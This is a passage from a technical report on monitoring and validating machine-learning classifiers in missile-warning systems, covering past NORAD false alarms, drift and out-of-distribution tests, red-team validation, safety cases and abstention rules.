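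The list of cases is also selective. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of false data from NORAD's computers and communications before June 1980, although NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. The Archive adds that several false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis also stayed secret for many years and that, according to the nuclear security specialist Bruce Blair, warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. Staff probably dismissed most of the missing cases quickly, so the famous alarms may make people look slower to recognise false warnings than they usually were. A far stronger bias is that the list could hardly include a false alarm that ended in nuclear war, since few people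 would have survived to compile it.

Even the official lists differ on whether the false warning of 6 June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, includes one on that date, while Senators Hart and Goldwater leave it out. Brown's memorandum, written the next day, records only the lower-level missile display conference, as does NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The senators are therefore probably right, but with so few events, any rate calculated from them will depend on which list is used.

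Circumstances also helped. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In 1979 the satellites and radars detected no attack, which was convincing because staff could see that they were working. It would have been much weaker evidence if an enemy had been jamming them. When the Soviet Union did launch missiles in March 1980, working sensors allowed staff to settle the case. According to a memorandum published by the State Department, the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Waiting for the impact was a good test because the missiles were not aimed at the United States.

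Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. The article in War on the Rocks recommends training with simulated surprise attacks that depart from the script. Commanders could record how often crews accept a warning that is "true" within the exercise, and run the same exercise with and without novelty flags to test whether the flags make crews more dismissive. Crews who know they are in an exercise may be more willing to believe in an attack than on an ordinary night. Hiding the exercise from them would give better evidence, but it would also mean showing a realistic false attack to people on duty, which is how the alarm of November 1979 began.

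## Finding whether the model, the sensor or the environment is at fault

A novelty flag shows that an input was unusual, but not why. A sensor that has drifted out of calibration, a faulty software update and a cloud of volcanic ash could all produce the same score. They need different remedies, and the wrong one can do harm. If engineers retrain a classifier on images from a miscalibrated sensor, it will learn to treat the error as normal and may misread good images once they recalibrate the sensor.

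The images alone may not show whether the model, the sensor or the environment is at fault. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) lists seasonal change, cloud and sensor wear as shifts that can occur within data from a single satellite source. Staff therefore need tests that examine one possible cause at a time.

### Four tests, in order

1. *Test the sensor against known references.* Staff measure something whose true position or brightness they already know.
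2. *Replay stored inputs through the model.* Engineers run old recordings through the classifier and compare its raw scores with those it gave when it entered service.
3. *Compare with a second sensor that views the same scene.* Staff check whether both sets of data look unusual, or only one.
4. *Test recent inputs as a batch.* Engineers compare the last few hundred or thousand inputs with those from a reference period.

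A satellite in a well-known orbit is a convenient reference for checking a ground radar, and the American warning radars already track satellites as a secondary task. Planned launches could serve as references for an infrared satellite. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches partly by whether warning sensors will probably detect them, so staff know in advance about some launches that a working satellite should detect. If the satellite records one of these at the wrong brightness or position, the fault occurred before the data reached the classifier. A correct reading shows only that the sensor works in conditions like those of that launch.

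Replay tests the software. If the old recordings now give scores that differ from the old ones by more than tiny rounding differences, the program, its weights or its hardware has changed. Engineers can narrow this down by feeding the recordings both directly into the classifier and through the software that prepares images for it. If the scores are wrong only in the second case, the fault is in the preparation software. Matching scores show that the classifier is the same as before, but not that it suits present conditions. Replay also doesn't test equipment further along the chain, such as the chip that failed in 1980.

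Replaying stored recordings in a live warning system is also dangerous, because they can look like real events. Strategic Command's earlier directive on theatre warning, *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), has rules for exercises that would suit replay tests too. Staff must clearly identify exercise data and keep it separate from real data, and must notify the Missile Warning Center 30 minutes before injecting it and again five minutes before. Engineers could avoid most of the risk by replaying recordings on a separate copy of the classifier, but this would not reveal a fault in the operational hardware.

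Sensors are easiest to compare when two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles. If only one satellite's data get high novelty scores, the likely cause is a fault in that satellite or an effect of its viewing angle, such as glare. If both satellites' data get high scores, the event itself is more likely to be unusual. However, two satellites of the same design may share a flaw, and a classifier that processes data from both can misread both.

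A similar comparison could reveal faults in communications. According to a passage Hayes quotes, event data travel to the correlation centre over two paths, a fast one and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software there discards the duplicate. If the software compared the two copies before discarding one, a difference would show that one path had altered the message.

The batch test comes last because it can detect a change without showing where the change came from. Its result is much more informative once the sensor and the software have passed their own tests.

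### How a batch reveals a small drift

Suppose an OOD detector's scores for familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then wrongly flags 5% of them. During one shift, sixteen inputs get these scores:

0.3, 1.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6, 1.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8

None of the sixteen scores crosses the threshold, but their average is 0.8. The average of sixteen independent familiar scores has a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25, so this average is 3.2 standard deviations above the familiar mean. Chance would produce such a result in about one shift in 1,500. This calculation assumes that the scores come from sixteen separate events. Sixteen frames of one launch would provide little more evidence than a single score because they share the same missile, weather and viewing angle.

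A two-sample test makes the same kind of comparison without assuming a bell curve. It starts from the hypothesis that recent inputs and reference inputs come from the same population, and measures how surprising the difference between them would then be. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two running totals:

D = max over s of |share of reference scores below s − share of recent scores below s|

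In the example, about 58% of reference scores lie below 0.2 and none of the sixteen do, so D is 0.58. With sixteen inputs and a very large reference set, D exceeds 0.33 by chance only 5% of the time.

Images are harder to compare than single scores because each contains thousands of numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried several ways to reduce each image to a few numbers before testing for a shift. The method that worked best overall used the classifier's softmax outputs, with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class. With ten classes, they reported a shift only if at least one test was significant at the 0.5% level, which kept the overall rate of false reports to about 5%. Engineers can add this method to a finished classifier.

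The table gives the share of trials in which the method detected a simulated change in two standard sets of small images.

| Change | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 50% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Heavy noise | 27% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
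| Some or all images of one class missing | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The method detected 28% of all the simulated changes with 20 inputs and 47% with 100. If missile warning is at all similar, testing only the six to 20 launches in a quiet shift at Buckley would miss most drifts. Engineers would do better to include every candidate detection, such as aircraft and glare, because there are many more of these than launches.

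Batch tests are also weak when only a few inputs change. With 100 inputs, the method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better when few inputs change. A single unprecedented launch among 1,000 ordinary detections would barely alter the batch, so a warning system would need to test individual inputs as well as batches.

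A large batch causes the opposite problem, making the test sensitive enough to detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the official training and test images of the MNIST handwritten digits, which were supposed to be equivalent. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right, but this had no worrying effect on the classifier.

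To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they trained a second program, a *domain classifier*, to tell reference images from recent ones. Experts can then label the recent images that it identifies as recent with the highest confidence, and engineers can check the original classifier's answers against those labels. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample, or 10 to 100 of every 10,000 images. For a warning classifier, analysts could probably label glare and aircraft this way, but they couldn't label examples of a nuclear attack.

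Ekim and colleagues adapted the domain classifier to satellite images. Their method groups reference and recent images by their features, labels groups with few reference images as unfamiliar, and trains a simple classifier on those labels. It distinguished eastern from western Europe with an AUROC of 0.89, and floods in the American Midwest from floods in Nepal with an AUROC of 1.00. A satellite that has moved to a new region may be working properly, so a strong result from such a test is not evidence of a fault. The method's AUROC was only 0.56 when the new class was motorways and other main roads, and even a version trained with the true labels reached just 0.63.

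None of this protects against an opponent, who could try to change the inputs without changing the few numbers used in the test. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such a change is possible, but consider it very unlikely to happen by accident.

### Testing continuously

Staff who ran a batch test at the 5% level every day would get about 18 false reports of drift a year. They would also have to wait for each batch to fill. Sequential tests update the evidence after every input and control the risk of a false report over the whole period of use. One family of these tests, conformal martingales, dates from work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003 and can be understood as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

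For each new input, the software computes p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one. (A small random adjustment deals with ties.) If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each input by a betting factor that averages exactly 1 when nothing has changed. A simple choice is

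b(p) = 1.5 − p

Unusually high scores have a small p and increase the capital, while low scores reduce it. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

This example uses the same sixteen scores, with a large set of reference scores already stored. The first score, 0.3, has a p-value of 0.38 and multiplies the capital by 1.12. The fifth, 1.4, has a p-value of 0.08 and multiplies it by 1.42. The capital passes 20 at the thirteenth input and ends at about 47, so the test would report a drift before the shift was over, again without any single score crossing the detector's threshold.

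A long quiet period makes this test slower to detect drift. With the same betting rule, the capital typically falls to about 0.01 after 100 ordinary inputs. A drift like the one in the example would then take about 30 inputs to detect instead of 13. Engineers can restart the test regularly or stop the capital from falling below 1, but they then lose the lifetime guarantee and can limit only the average rate of false reports.

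The guarantee also requires that the order of the inputs carries no information when nothing is wrong. Satellite data do not meet this condition, because sunlight, cloud and background change in regular cycles. A test that started at noon could report drift at sunset even if nothing was wrong. Comparing each input only with reference inputs from the same hour, season and region would help, but neighbouring inputs would still share the same weather. Rabanser and colleagues left streams of related data as an open problem for their method.

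### A fourth rating for theatre warning

In the American theatre warning system, each element, such as a ground station, already has an overall rating for a given area equal to the worst of its sensor, processor and communications ratings. When staff report an outage, they also give its cause and estimate when service will return.

The satellite sensor rating depends on whether enough satellites supply good data to meet the system's stated accuracy, and an area can be green only if two satellites cover all of it. In the 2004 directive, USSTRATCOM based the processor rating on whether the processor can handle data from an event and produce a warning report. A classifier that mislabeled every event would not lower that rating as long as the processor kept producing reports.

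A fourth rating, for the model, would need its own standards. One possible set is:

- *Green:* the replayed scores match, and either recent inputs show no drift or a labelled sample shows that the drift is harmless.
- *Yellow:* recent inputs have drifted and nobody yet knows whether accuracy has suffered, or there are too few inputs to test.
- *Red:* the replayed scores do not match, or accuracy on a labelled sample has fallen below the agreed minimum.

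Staff would have to set this rating separately for each area, because a classifier that is reliable over desert can be unreliable over snow. They would also have to record the exact model version. The directive already requires each situation report to give the current software version, and the report format has space for anomalies, so model versions and drift results could go in that report.

The rule that staff report any outage longer than two minutes would not work for drift, because at 1,000 detections a day, collecting 100 inputs takes nearly two and a half hours. A green rating would therefore describe the recent past. A mismatch in replay could turn the rating red at once, but retraining might take weeks.

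The worst-of rule may also lower an element's rating too readily when a model is included. Suppose the sensor, processor and communications are each green 99% of the time, independently of one another. The element is then green about 97% of the time. Adding a model that is green 90% of the time, also independently, lowers that to about 87%, even if operators can still read the satellite data well without it. It would be better to show the model's rating beside the other three and let it lower the element's rating only where the element cannot produce reports without the model.

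### The Air Force classifier that met a new view

A single failure can follow several changes made at once, as it did in a US Air Force test. Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, apparently from December 2021, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target recognition program had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

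The 90% in the title was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy measured on the new data. Simpson blamed the training data. The article does not give the number of test images or suggest the program was in operational use.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published result cannot show how much each mattered. Replaying the original data would presumably have reproduced the original good results and ruled out a software fault. To separate the remaining causes, the testers could have varied one factor at a time across the eight combinations of two sensors, two angles and one or several missiles. If accuracy fell at the steep angle with either sensor, the remedy would be more training images from above. If it fell only with the new sensor, engineers could first try converting its images to match the old sensor's.

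A batch test might have helped less than expected because the program's confidence stayed high. A test on softmax shares would have worked only if the pattern of labels had changed in some other way. A simple ODD monitor would have been more certain to flag the problem, because the testers knew the sensor and the angle before the program received any images.

A new viewing angle does not always reduce a classifier's accuracy. In one experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, a classifier trained on household objects seen from one side had to recognise them from the other. Their test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. An alert about the new angle would have been correct whether or not accuracy had fallen, and only labelled examples could show whether the classifier was still fit for use.

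### Familiar inputs with false contents

Some failures come from wrong information, even though the sensor and the software work as designed and nothing looks unusual. CNN reported a probable example on 18 September 2026. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

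Much about the AI's role remains uncertain. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attribute the misidentification to the chatbot, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. CNN could not identify the cargo or determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's report leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how the error was discovered. The firmest conclusion is that, according to CNN's sources, someone used AI to prepare a false report and the military nearly acted on it.

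The chatbot case is relevant here because the finished report probably looked ordinary, although a chatbot is not a targeting classifier and nobody has suggested that its input was out-of-distribution. According to Ynetnews, the analyst used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting. A novelty detector run on the document would probably not have flagged it. The four tests would also have missed the error unless staff had treated the report's sources as they would a sensor and checked its claim about the cargo against the original manifest and a separate source. Hindustan Times reports that, according to officials, the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

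Outdated information can also look normal. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software. The public evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school or misread an image of it, though critics have blamed overreliance on AI.

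A database entry can match the training data perfectly and still be years out of date, so the useful checks are of the record's age and source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This is closer to comparing two sensors than to detecting novelty, and it would work only if the public map were more current than the military record.

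### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the tests find | Most likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misreads known references | The sensor | Recalibrate it, and keep its data out of the classifier until it passes |
| Stored inputs no longer give their old scores | The model's software or hardware | Remove the classifier from use and restore the approved version |
| Both pass, but only one of two sensors gives unusual data | Glare, interference or an untested angle | Restrict use to data from the other sensor while the condition lasts |
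| Recent inputs have drifted, and labelled samples are still mostly right | A harmless change in the environment | Keep the classifier in use and update the detector's reference data |
| Recent inputs have drifted, and labelled samples are often wrong | A harmful change in the environment | Restrict use to conditions where accuracy holds, and retrain; remove the classifier if nobody can separate those conditions |
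| Everything looks normal, but an independent source contradicts the answer | False or outdated information, or an ordinary error by the classifier | Withhold the answer, trace its sources and correct the record |

Recalibration is the right response only when the sensor has failed its own test. Even if the sensor passes, the classifier can need replacing, as when a replacement satellite works correctly but produces images unlike its predecessor's.

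Retraining is the slowest remedy, and Krumpl and colleagues found that it can also change how well the OOD detector works. Engineers therefore need to replace the stored scores used for replay, set a new threshold and test the detector again before the classifier goes back into service.

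## Validating the monitor without examples of what matters

An OOD detector can fail by flagging familiar inputs or by missing novel ones. Engineers can measure the first kind of error well because familiar inputs arrive every day. To measure misses, they need novel inputs, but the events that would produce the most important ones, such as a large nuclear attack, have never occurred. Every test for misses therefore relies on substitutes, and how well its result predicts real performance depends on how closely they resemble the novel inputs that eventually arrive.

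### Measuring wrong flags

The invented warning system produces 1,000 detections a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. If its out-of-distribution detector flags 1,500 of them, the estimated false flag rate is 5%. If the inputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.75% to 5.25%. A single novel event among the 30,000 would barely change the estimate.

Detections on the same day share weather and sunlight, so the inputs are not independent. Suppose the false flag rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The month then amounts to 30 independent readings instead of 30,000, and the interval widens to about 4.3% to 5.7%, which is still precise enough to plan staffing. A year of data would narrow the interval and cover every season, but it would not show how wartime jamming would affect the rate.

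### The rule of three

Now suppose engineers test the detector on n independent novel inputs and it flags them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Novel inputs tested | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
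| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 novelties without a miss, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the detector misses one, the first figure rises to about 470. Good detectors can also fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would miss at least one of 300 novelties 78% of the time.

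These numbers refer to independent novelties, not images. If a team designs ten novelties and makes 30 variants of each, and the detector catches or misses all the variants of a design together, the test has only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

### Where test novelties can come from

The easiest method uses data the engineers already have. They remove one class from the training data, retrain the classifier and its detector, and count how many examples of the missing class the detector flags. A good result shows that a detector built this way can flag that class when it is missing from the training data. But the version that enters service will have been trained on every class, and that retraining may have changed how well its detector works.

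The number of classes also limits the evidence. Inkawhich's 250 runs on radar images drew on only ten vehicle types, which can be divided into seven known and three unfamiliar in 120 ways. Ten types provide at most ten independent examples of an unfamiliar vehicle, however many images there are of each. Somebody had also already found, imaged and labelled all ten, so they may be a poor guide to an enemy's secret vehicle.

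Holding out a region or a period tests the detector on changes that nobody designed. For example, engineers could build a classifier and detector from data recorded before April 2024, then test both on recordings of Iran's four missile campaigns since then. This would show how the detector responds to real mass launches, and analysts could check whether the classifier's answers were right. But four campaigns by one country are very little evidence. Even if they were independent and the detector flagged all four, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 53%. The engineers could also use this test only once, because any change they made after seeing the results would be fitted to those campaigns.

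Simulation is probably the only way to get 3,000 novelties. Engineers can change one condition at a time, such as the satellite's viewing angle, and find the point at which the detector begins to miss launches. But the result holds only within the simulation, and the detector may flag inputs just because they look simulated. To check for this, engineers should also simulate familiar launches. If the detector flags 60% of those but only 5% of real familiar launches, much of its apparent success with simulated attacks may come from flaws in the simulation.

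Engineers can also run the detector silently beside the live system, recording its flags without showing them to operators. This is the best way to measure the false flag rate, the number of checks staff would face, and the running time on the real equipment. It is a very poor way to measure misses, because if one novel event occurred every 1,000 days, collecting 300 would take about 800 years. Staff would also have to examine unflagged inputs to discover a miss. If a million inputs included one novel event, a random audit of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

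### Why the bound does not carry over

The rule of three applies only when future novelties come from the same population as the test novelties. Let q be the share of future novelties that belong to kinds missing from the test. The detector might miss all of those, so the upper bound on its overall miss rate becomes

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 300 test novelties and q at 20%, the bound is 0.8% + 20% = 20.8%. Using 3,000 test novelties would reduce it only to 20.1%. Nobody knows q for missile warning, and an opponent who learns what the test covered can try to push q towards 100%.

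A test can mislead even if it includes every kind of novelty, because the mix may change. Suppose 290 of the 300 test novelties are industrial fires and ten are launches of unfamiliar missile types, and the detector flags them all. The bound on its miss rate is 1% for the test's mix but 26% for the missiles alone. In a war that brings many new missiles and few new kinds of fire, the relevant figure would be much closer to 26%.

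### Red teams and the SAIL-ON programme

A red team removes one bias by designing novelties without telling the developers what they are. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this on a large scale between 2019 and 2023. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA criticised research in which the same people developed a solution and created the novelty used to test it. It defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. Its examples included chess in which the objective changes and poker in which sevens suddenly become wild.

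Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that the programme put a firewall between six evaluation teams and ten teams that built AI agents. The evaluation teams wrote software to generate changes in games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, and in image and activity recognition. They sorted the changes into eight types. In chess, for instance, an opponent might use a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return after a delay. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one.

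The secrecy was limited because the agent builders helped revise the list of types, so their programs faced unknown examples of known types. DARPA also originally planned for the evaluation teams to give the builders their software for use in evaluations, and it asked for generators whose output the builders could not easily predict. A warning system's red team would have similar difficulties, since it might share the developers' assumptions about the enemy, and each round of testing would teach the developers something about how the red team thinks.

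Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe a trial in which an agent first faces ordinary instances, such as normal games. At a point unknown to the agent, the rules or surroundings change and stay changed. After each instance, the agent reports its estimated probability that a change has occurred. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it happens and never before. A separate measure counts how many instances pass before a correct report.

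They rejected several common measures, including balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on changed and unchanged instances. A useless agent that always reports a change, or never does, still scores 50%. Under their own measure, a single false report fails the whole trial, so the score depends heavily on how many ordinary games come before the change. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a false report in each ordinary game and recognises every change at once. If each trial opens with 50 ordinary games, the agent will pass only about 60% of trials.

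*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives one team's Monopoly results, as measured by an independent evaluator. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, with a change introduced in one game and kept for the rest. The three kinds of change were apparently new classes of thing, new attributes and new ways of representing the game. The table gives the team's results and the best results among its competitors.

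| Change | Detected | Best competitor's detection | Games won | Best competitor's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
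| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

Detection varied from 32% to 90% depending on the change, so an average would describe few of the cases well. These are early results from the programme, and later agents may have done better. But because the change persisted, an agent could play many altered games before detecting it, whereas a warning classifier's detector might get only one chance to detect an attack.

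The evaluators' grades did not reliably predict what the agent would detect. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the grades were meant to describe how hard a novelty was to detect and to accommodate, yet this team's agent detected hard class changes slightly more often than easy ones. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. So a supplier's claim to have tested a detector on "hard" novelties is difficult to interpret.

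How well an agent detected a change was also fairly separate from how well it coped. The Monopoly agent won 82% of its games after hard changes in representation, more than in unaltered games, although it detected only 32% of those changes. After hard class changes, it detected more of the changes but won only 29% of its games. Holder and colleagues found more generally that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that some agents coped because the change did not affect anything they relied on. A classifier's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is therefore poor evidence of how well its detector works.

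The image and activity recognition tasks are the closest to missile warning. Holder and colleagues explain that agents in games could explore, while agents in these tasks needed feedback, such as labels for some of the novel images. Nobody could be expected to supply a warning classifier with labels in the first minutes of an attack. People did better than the AI agents in at least one of the games, a version of Angry Birds with physical changes that was used as a test in *NovPhy* (2023).

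The military scenario used a scoring rule that would not suit missile warning. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent received one point for detecting and characterising the novelty and completing its mission, and half a point if it understood the novelty only enough to justify aborting. Partial credit may well be reasonable for aborting a strike, but a warning classifier that withheld its answer during a real attack might deserve no credit.

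Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties, and the methods for generating them, makes the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider the separation essential. Outside review would be even harder for a classified warning system, so validation would depend heavily on a government test team that does not answer to the developers. DARPA planned for such a team in SAIL-ON.

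### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each learned component must do to control them. They want a detector's requirements to include numbers, such as a minimum detection rate and a maximum false flag rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". For missile warning, one requirement might be to flag at least 90% of launches simulated at a forbidden viewing angle while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of ordinary detections.

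The table applies their review to a warning classifier.

| Claim in the safety case | What a detector can contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the stated operating conditions | Flags on other data from those conditions, which reveal gaps | Recordings of events too rare or dangerous to collect |
| Operators will know when an input is unfamiliar | A measured false flag rate, and detection rates for named kinds of novelty | Detection rates for kinds that nobody has tested |
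| The assumptions behind the case still hold in service | A log of flags and signs of drift | An estimate of how often, and how far, real inputs will depart from the design conditions |
| The whole system is acceptably safe | Nothing sufficient by itself | Evidence of how misses and wrong flags affect later decisions |

Hodge and colleagues object that some researchers equate "in-distribution" with "safe" and "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". Even a detector that is right 99% of the time can allow a disaster in the other 1%. They also report that most research examines only the learned component and doesn't trace how its errors affect the rest of the system. For a warning system, engineers would need to know whether a missed novelty leads to a wrong report or a later check catches it.

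Few papers report a detector's running time, and even fewer report its worst-case running time, which matters when a missile is in flight. Hodge and colleagues also cite a comparison of 20 detectors whose overall performance fell when the training labels were unreliable, so the safety case needs evidence about the labels as well as the inputs. If engineers retrain the classifier or the detector, they also have to update the safety case.

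A narrow claim about the detector is much easier to defend than a general one. Engineers could show that it catches most launches at forbidden angles, most aircraft types removed from the training data, and most designs from an independent red team, reporting how many independent novelties each figure is based on. They could not honestly combine these figures into one miss rate for "unknown threats", so the safety case would have to show that the system remains acceptably safe even if the detector misses an unprecedented event.

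### How tuning inflates the results

Most detectors have adjustable settings, and developers often choose a detector from many candidates. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the usual approaches are to tune detectors on held-out OOD data or to pick the one with the best average across benchmarks. Both are sensible during development, but the data used for tuning or selection can no longer provide a fair test of the detector.

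Suppose a team tries 20 detectors on 50 novelties each, and every detector has a true miss rate of 10%. A typical one will miss about five. If their errors are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one will miss no more than two. The team would pick that detector and report a miss rate of 4% or lower, although the detector, like the others, would miss 10% of fresh novelties. Real detectors tend to miss many of the same inputs, which reduces this effect.

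Tuning a monitor to the content of a test can inflate the result much more than lucky selection does. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their networks the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the networks misclassified far fewer of those objects as familiar. A developer who had studied the unfamiliar objects in a test could gain a similar advantage without intending to cheat. Hodge and colleagues warn that models can do well on "known" OOD data and poorly on unseen kinds.

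The remedy is for an independent team to keep a final set of novel inputs away from the developers and use it once, after the developers have finalised the classifier, the detector and the threshold. The set must contain different kinds of novelty from those used for tuning. If the developers tuned the detector on 500 images of volcanic ash, another 500 would show only that it can recognise volcanic ash. If the detector fails the final test and the developers repair it, the independent team needs a new set. Creating that set may be the most expensive part of validating a mature system.

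## Abstaining and confirming with a second kind of sensor

Even a well-tested detector is useful only if people know what to do when it flags an input. The simplest response, called abstention, is for the software to withhold the classifier's answer and pass the sensor data to the operators, who look for other evidence. They must then judge the event without the classifier, and how difficult that is depends on what other evidence is available. For a missile attack on North America, the most important other evidence comes from radar.

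### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

A selective classifier is one that may abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a pair (f, g). The classifier's ordinary answer is f(x), and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it withholds it. Two numbers describe its performance:

coverage = E[g(x)], the share of inputs that get an answer

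selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage, the error rate among those answers

Suppose a warning classifier receives 1,000 events and would misclassify 50 of them. If it withholds 100 answers, 41 of which would have been wrong, it answers the other 900 and gets 9 wrong. Its coverage is then 90%, and its selective risk is 9/900, or 1%, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Most systems abstain when confidence falls below a bar. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers of 1957 and 1970, derives the bar from costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong one E, and an abstention A. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it costs (1 − p) × E on average. The classifier should therefore answer when

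(1 − p) × E ≤ A, which means p ≥ 1 − A/E

If abstaining costs 5 and an error costs 100, the bar is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. The earlier launch report, with 94% confidence, would fall just short, because answering would cost 6 on average and abstaining would cost 5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether p is above the bar, not its exact value.

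A single penalty for all errors is too simple for missile warning, where a false report and a missed launch do different kinds of harm. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a false report of a launch, 500 for a missed launch and 5 for abstaining. The classifier should then report a launch only if its probability is above 99.5%, and report no launch only if that probability is below 1%. An event with a 2% chance of being a launch is probably harmless, but the classifier should still pass it to a person.

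Nobody can state these costs with much confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same objection about deciding when an autopilot should disengage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two alternatives that don't require stating costs: fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Both count every input equally, so a classifier that answers on 99.9% of 1,000 daily detections could still abstain on the only launch.

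The penalty for abstaining also depends on the fallback. It is low when radar can soon confirm or rule out the detection. If the radar is out of action, the penalty might rise from 5 to 30, which would lower the confidence required to give an answer to 0.70. Operators would then receive less certain answers just when an attack might have degraded the data. Lowering the threshold could still be the best policy, but only if the confidence figures remain accurate.

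### Why unfamiliar inputs undermine the rule

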